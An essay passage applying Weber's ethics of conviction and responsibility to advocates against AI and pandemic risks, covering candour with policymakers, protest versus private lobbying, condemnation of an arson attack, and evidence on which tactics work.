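Ruth clearly follows an ethic of responsibility, but Daniel is not quite Weber's man of conviction, because Weber's trade unionist may be thinking about injustice and not about himself. Weber separately warns people like Daniel that anyone who wants to save his soul should not try to do it through politics. Political power rests on force, and whoever uses it must accept some responsibility for what that force does. Weber also thought that vanity, the need to stand in the foreground, was a constant danger to politicians, because it tempts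 them to care about the impression they make and to take the outcome lightly.

Weber concluded that the ethics of conviction and responsibility complete each other, and that only someone with both has a calling for politics. He suspected that nine out of ten people who proclaimed their convictions in the revolution of his day were windbags. But he was moved by the mature person who truly feels responsible for the consequences and who at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He thought nobody could give a rule for when to stop weighing consequences.

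### Asking for what one wants

Whether an advocate who cares about results will make moderate demands depends on the odds, though people often assume that she always will. Suppose, using invented figures, that Ruth's organisation can campaign for one of two laws on dangerous virus research. A ban would halve the risk from laboratories but has a 1% chance of passing. An inspection law would cut the risk by only 5% but has a 40% chance. In expectation, campaigning for the ban removes 0.5% of the risk and campaigning for inspections removes 2%, so Ruth should ask for inspections.

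If the ban had a 5% chance, however, it would remove 2.5%, and she should ask for the ban. Few people can tell a 1% chance in politics from a 5% one. The two campaigns may also affect each other. A demand for a ban might make inspections look like a reasonable compromise, or it might persuade ministers that the campaigners are cranks not worth meeting.

Weber would have seen some sense in asking for the ban. He ends his lecture by saying that people would never have attained the possible if they had not repeatedly reached for the impossible. This defends conviction by its results, and it has the usual bias of such histories, since we mostly remember the seemingly impossible demands that succeeded.

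In 2023, Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for a moratorium on training more powerful AI systems. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him the next day what he had hoped to achieve, since governments would probably not agree. Yudkowsky replied that he too had thought it very unlikely, and had assumed that the idea had no popular support. But friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it, and it then seemed "foolish and to lack dignity" not even to try to say what ought to be done. He said there was no cleverer plan behind the article.

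Daniel could have given the answer about dignity. But Yudkowsky had believed for years that the danger was extreme, and he published the demand only after hearing that it might find supporters. This suggests that the chance of success mattered to him, though he still expected everyone to die. Even "dignity" was partly about results for him, since he had earlier defined it in terms of the log odds of survival.

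Yudkowsky defended the timing of his call for a halt entirely by its expected consequences. Patel worried that calling for a halt before AI was dangerous would look like crying wolf, and suggested waiting for a more powerful model. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do. He said that if it did not end the world, companies might build it into everything, making a halt harder both technically and politically.

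### Advocates who reason like Ruth

John Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024) shows what advocacy looks like when a whole organisation tries to follow an ethic of responsibility. Bliss studied lawyers and other legal advocates who work to prevent human extinction and similar disasters. He interviewed 53 people over three years and, for five months in 2021 and 2022, observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation with members around the world.

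Bliss is open about his sympathies. He came to share the group's concern, kept attending its meetings after the observation ended, and invited participants to comment on a draft. He thinks this rapport probably affects some of his interpretations. The study is therefore better evidence of how these advocates see themselves than of how closely their conduct matches that view.

These advocates see future generations as their main constituency, but people who do not yet exist cannot instruct them as clients normally instruct lawyers. Some participants therefore refused to say that they "represent" future people. Others assumed that future people would at least want their basic needs met and their choices left open, which extinction would prevent. One thought it "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people now alive, because they tend to neglect unlikely dangers and distant generations.

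Most participants also felt accountable to people alive today, and judged their own spending by what it could have done for them. They reminded one another that if an event about future generations cost $5,000, the same money could have saved a child from a preventable disease. This comparison made Ruth leave her job. The organisation concentrated on engineered pandemics early in the study, but moved towards AI when new opportunities for legal and political action appeared.

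Bliss found that members expected one another to admit uncertainty and were suspicious of anyone who sounded too sure. They also expected criticism. Meetings often included a round of counterarguments, and some organisations in the field pay prizes for the best case against their own priorities. Bliss calls this "supportive dissent" because members were also very kind to one another. Weekly meetings began with personal news and thanks, and colleagues praised one another for arguing well even when they disagreed.

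Another norm, "deliberative rationality", made members wary of choosing causes based on strong feelings. Some noticed that they lacked the emotions one might expect in people trying to save billions of lives. One gave money to fight global poverty as an outlet, explaining that "my heart is there" while their head was with the long-term future. In Weber's terms, these advocates have a strong sense of proportion and responsibility but may have too little passion.

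They were also reluctant to identify strongly with a movement. They preferred to unite around a way of reasoning, which Bliss calls an "epistemic identity", because they feared that loyalty to a group would make it harder to change their minds. One participant remembered that left-wing demonstrations had offered "a sense of belonging and having a clear enemy", and did not get the same warm glow from this work. If friendship and group identity help activists keep going, a movement whose members distrust both may struggle to recruit and keep people.

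The norm of uncertainty caused trouble outside the organisation. Participants told Bliss that they often played down their doubts to policymakers, and one said that "you need to speak a different dialect with them". This misleads a policymaker if she would have decided differently after hearing how unsure the advocates were. Otherwise it may be harmless, since a minister with ten minutes to spare does not need to hear about probability distributions.

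### Saying what one believes

Nate Soares thinks that advocates on AI more often mislead people in the opposite direction, by hiding how worried they are. In 2025 he urged people who fear that AI could kill everyone to say so plainly, including to politicians. He called for courage, meaning that people should name what they believe is the real problem, which they can do politely. He argued that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed and treat the belief as embarrassing too.

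He described a dinner at which he had encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

Soares also pointed to the reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which does not soften its message. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. These results are encouraging but selective, as Soares partly acknowledged. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and some of them may have disagreed. Some readers may also admire the book's frankness but be unwilling to vote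 for what it recommends.

The main dispute was about SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to make the bill stronger and present it openly as a measure against extinction. One drafter took the veto to mean that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought the mildness was part of the problem, because people who really believed that everyone might die would ask for more than annual reports. Politicians concluded that the bill was meant to protect established companies from competition.

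Soares conceded that a single veto fits both explanations. He recalled telling the drafters that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he warned that hindsight might have affected his memory. A critic replied that nobody had identified the politicians who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, and that such a bill would have given the companies lobbying against it more to attack. The critic thought officials had become more receptive because AI had improved, and that the advocates' manner had little to do with it. The drafter accepted that the endorsements were surprising but said that what worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

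Other objections concerned honesty. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may think a badly designed halt would make matters worse, so he can't honestly say "this should stop" without explaining what kind of stop he means. One objector compared this to Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime should end. They had a point, but what replaced the regime mattered a great deal. Another objector advised against presenting a belief as obvious to people who don't find it obvious.

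These objections limit Soares's advice but do not refute it. Candour requires people to state the view they hold, which for many will be less alarming than his. It also requires them to admit when they are unsure.

Some evidence suggests that concealment is common. The head of the think tank CeSIA admits in the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable, which its head now considers a mistake. CeSIA was also asked to sign a joint statement by about ten organisations, most of which had already signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The statement named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials who disagreed about a particular risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and submitted its own statement.

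The essay also reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About a third mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence", and one mentioned "takeover". The search will miss people who made the same point in other words, and many of these organisations may not be worried about extinction. Still, an official who read all the submissions would find little sign that anyone feared it.

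### Protest and quiet negotiation

Advocates must also choose whether to protest within the law. The British movement against nuclear weapons split over this in 1960. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, whose chairman, Canon John Collins, wanted its protests to stay legal. Russell resigned and helped to found the Committee of 100, which organised mass sit-downs. In September 1961, at the age of 89, he spent a week in prison.

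This looks like an ethic of conviction, and as symbolic protest it was hard to ignore. But Russell also defended civil disobedience by its results, arguing that newspapers took little notice of orderly protest and would report arrests. He had used quieter methods too, helping to start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had been meeting privately since 1957. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, under water and in space. Pugwash had helped to prepare the way, as had public fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis. Britain kept its bomb, so the marchers did not get their main demand. It is hard to say how much Russell's week in prison contributed, but he could use different methods at different times.

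Campaigners on AI are having a similar argument. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the field long preferred private meetings to public campaigns because many of its members feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology. Private access has limits when opponents have more of it. The head of CeSIA cites a count showing that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

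Public protest has so far been small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that concerns about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres will. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on those issues would drop extinction as soon as legislators began writing a law. He also thinks a clumsy popular movement could waste the credibility of the field's experts, which he considers its best asset.

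Ruth has reason to share Leicht's worry, since a law on data centres might do nothing about the danger she cares about. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whichever organised groups turn up. Daniel could be drawn to either method for a bad reason. He might protest so that he has done something visible, or prefer private meetings because they let him feel important and nobody can check what he said.

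### How each motive goes wrong

People who care only about results face a temptation to exaggerate. If preventing a catastrophe would save billions of lives, a misleading figure that wins one vote can seem justified. Weber found this pattern among revolutionary socialists during the First World War. Some said they would prefer several more years of war followed by a revolution to an immediate peace without one. Yet any of them trained in economics would have admitted that the revolution could not produce real socialism soon. They were ready to accept the vast and certain harm of a longer war for a modest, doubtful gain because they had given the goal a grand name.

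An advocate for pandemic preparedness could go wrong in the same way on a smaller scale. Suppose Ruth tells a minister that the risk this decade is 1 in 50 when she believes it is 1 in 1,000. The minister funds a stockpile. When a journalist discovers what Ruth believed, the minister stops trusting her, and perhaps everyone else who works on pandemics. An honest calculation would include that loss, but someone already tempted to mislead will probably underestimate the chance of discovery. An advocate who cites a small fear to hide a larger one runs the same risk, and also leaves the official designing a policy for the wrong problem.

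Conviction does not fully protect against dishonesty, since someone who is sure he is right may find it easy to believe whatever helps his cause. The more typical danger of conviction is a preference for purity over progress. In Weber's Germany, the Social Democrats did not want to taint themselves by taking part in the existing political order. Weber thought this helped prevent parliamentary government and left them without power.

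It can be hard to tell whether an advocate is refusing a compromise out of purity or good judgement. CeSIA gave up little by refusing to sign the joint statement, because it could submit its own. Refusing might have been a mistake if the group had needed CeSIA's signature to get a hearing. A campaigner who votes down an inspection law because it is not a ban should be able to explain how the defeat brings a ban closer. If she can only say that she wanted no part in a compromise, people whom inspections would have made safer have reason to complain.

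Advocates face a similar choice about whether to condemn their opponents. Some people who responded to Soares wanted campaigners to call those who build advanced AI evil, and argued that moral stigma had helped to end slavery and restrict chemical weapons. Others replied that a person can contribute to something terrible without being wicked, and that insults would make it harder to think clearly. An AI safety researcher at OpenAI said radicals often delay the causes they support. These historical examples show at most that stigma can accompany success. Stigma works better against a practice than against employees whom campaigners may want to persuade to resign or report a danger.

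### Violence

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. The arrest does not establish his guilt or motive. PauseAI, whose public online forum the man had reportedly used, said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

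Someone who expects everyone to die might try to defend such an attack by its results. Weber noticed how easily people who had preached love against violence began to call for one last violent deed that would end all violence. He compared this to German officers telling their soldiers before every offensive that this one would bring peace.

Ruth can reasonably reply that an attack on one person is certain to do harm and very unlikely to stop a technology that many companies are building. It would also discredit people who campaign lawfully and might make governments less willing to listen to them. But these are all estimates, and a desperate person may estimate badly. PauseAI added that violence "is antithetical to everything we stand for", an objection that doesn't depend on how likely violence is to succeed. An organisation that objected to violence only because it fails would imply that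 it might approve of violence that worked. This is the clearest case in which even an advocate who cares about results does better to act on a fixed conviction.

People should also let that conviction guide how they talk. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the race to build AI was to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

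*The AI safety movement needs normies* disagrees with some people's view that advocates should avoid talking about extinction in case it inspires violence. It notes that climate campaigners have described existential dangers for decades, with fewer attacks on oil executives than one might have feared. A political movement may reduce violence by giving frightened people something lawful to do. One comparison can't settle the question, and the two movements differ in many ways. But if advocates kept quiet, they would leave the subject to people with fewer scruples about violence.

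### Which tactics work

Violent campaigns have a poor record even when they are large and organised. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns tried to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, so the figures are only a rough guide for people who want a new law on laboratories. Campaigns that turn to violence may also have faced harsher opponents from the start.

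Nonviolent disruption has mixed effects on public support. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, people who learned that protesters had used extreme tactics, such as blocking a road, became less supportive of the movement. But Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg later found that a radical group could increase support for a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

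These findings are compatible because radicals may make themselves unpopular while helping others negotiate, as Russell's sit-downs could have helped the scientists at Pugwash. Ruth might accept that role if she thought it useful, but someone who wanted to win the argument personally would not enjoy it. However, the experiments measured opinions, which a government can ignore for a long time.

Quiet persuasion is also slow. The head of CeSIA cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of public opinion past about 3% of other people. If a careful conversation with a willing listener does so little, one meeting with a minister's busy adviser will probably achieve less. The essay therefore recommends that several independent people make the same case repeatedly. This work is dull,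 and hardly anyone who does it will know which meeting made the difference.

Campaigners also disagree about whether to begin with extinction or with more familiar harms, and the evidence is mixed. The focus groups described earlier responded best to a story that started with jobs and children. But one organiser who spent about a year at PauseAI trying to recruit people through other concerns gave up. When the administrators of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up. One failed appeal is weak evidence, though it does show how people acted rather than what they said they liked.

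Leaders in AI safety now seem to agree that the field needs more advocacy, whatever the tactics. In a survey for the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, they named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. But people invited to such a summit already share many assumptions, and their ranking does not show that advocacy works.

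The essay also argues from results, citing researcher Ryan Greenblatt's tentative estimate that the chance of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% to about 7% if governments replaced today's weak efforts with a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. The head of CeSIA, who admits to having a stake in the matter, adds that the United States has about 3.6 AI safety researchers for every advocate. If so, one more advocate could well contribute more than one more researcher, provided she is good at the work and officials can trust what she tells them.
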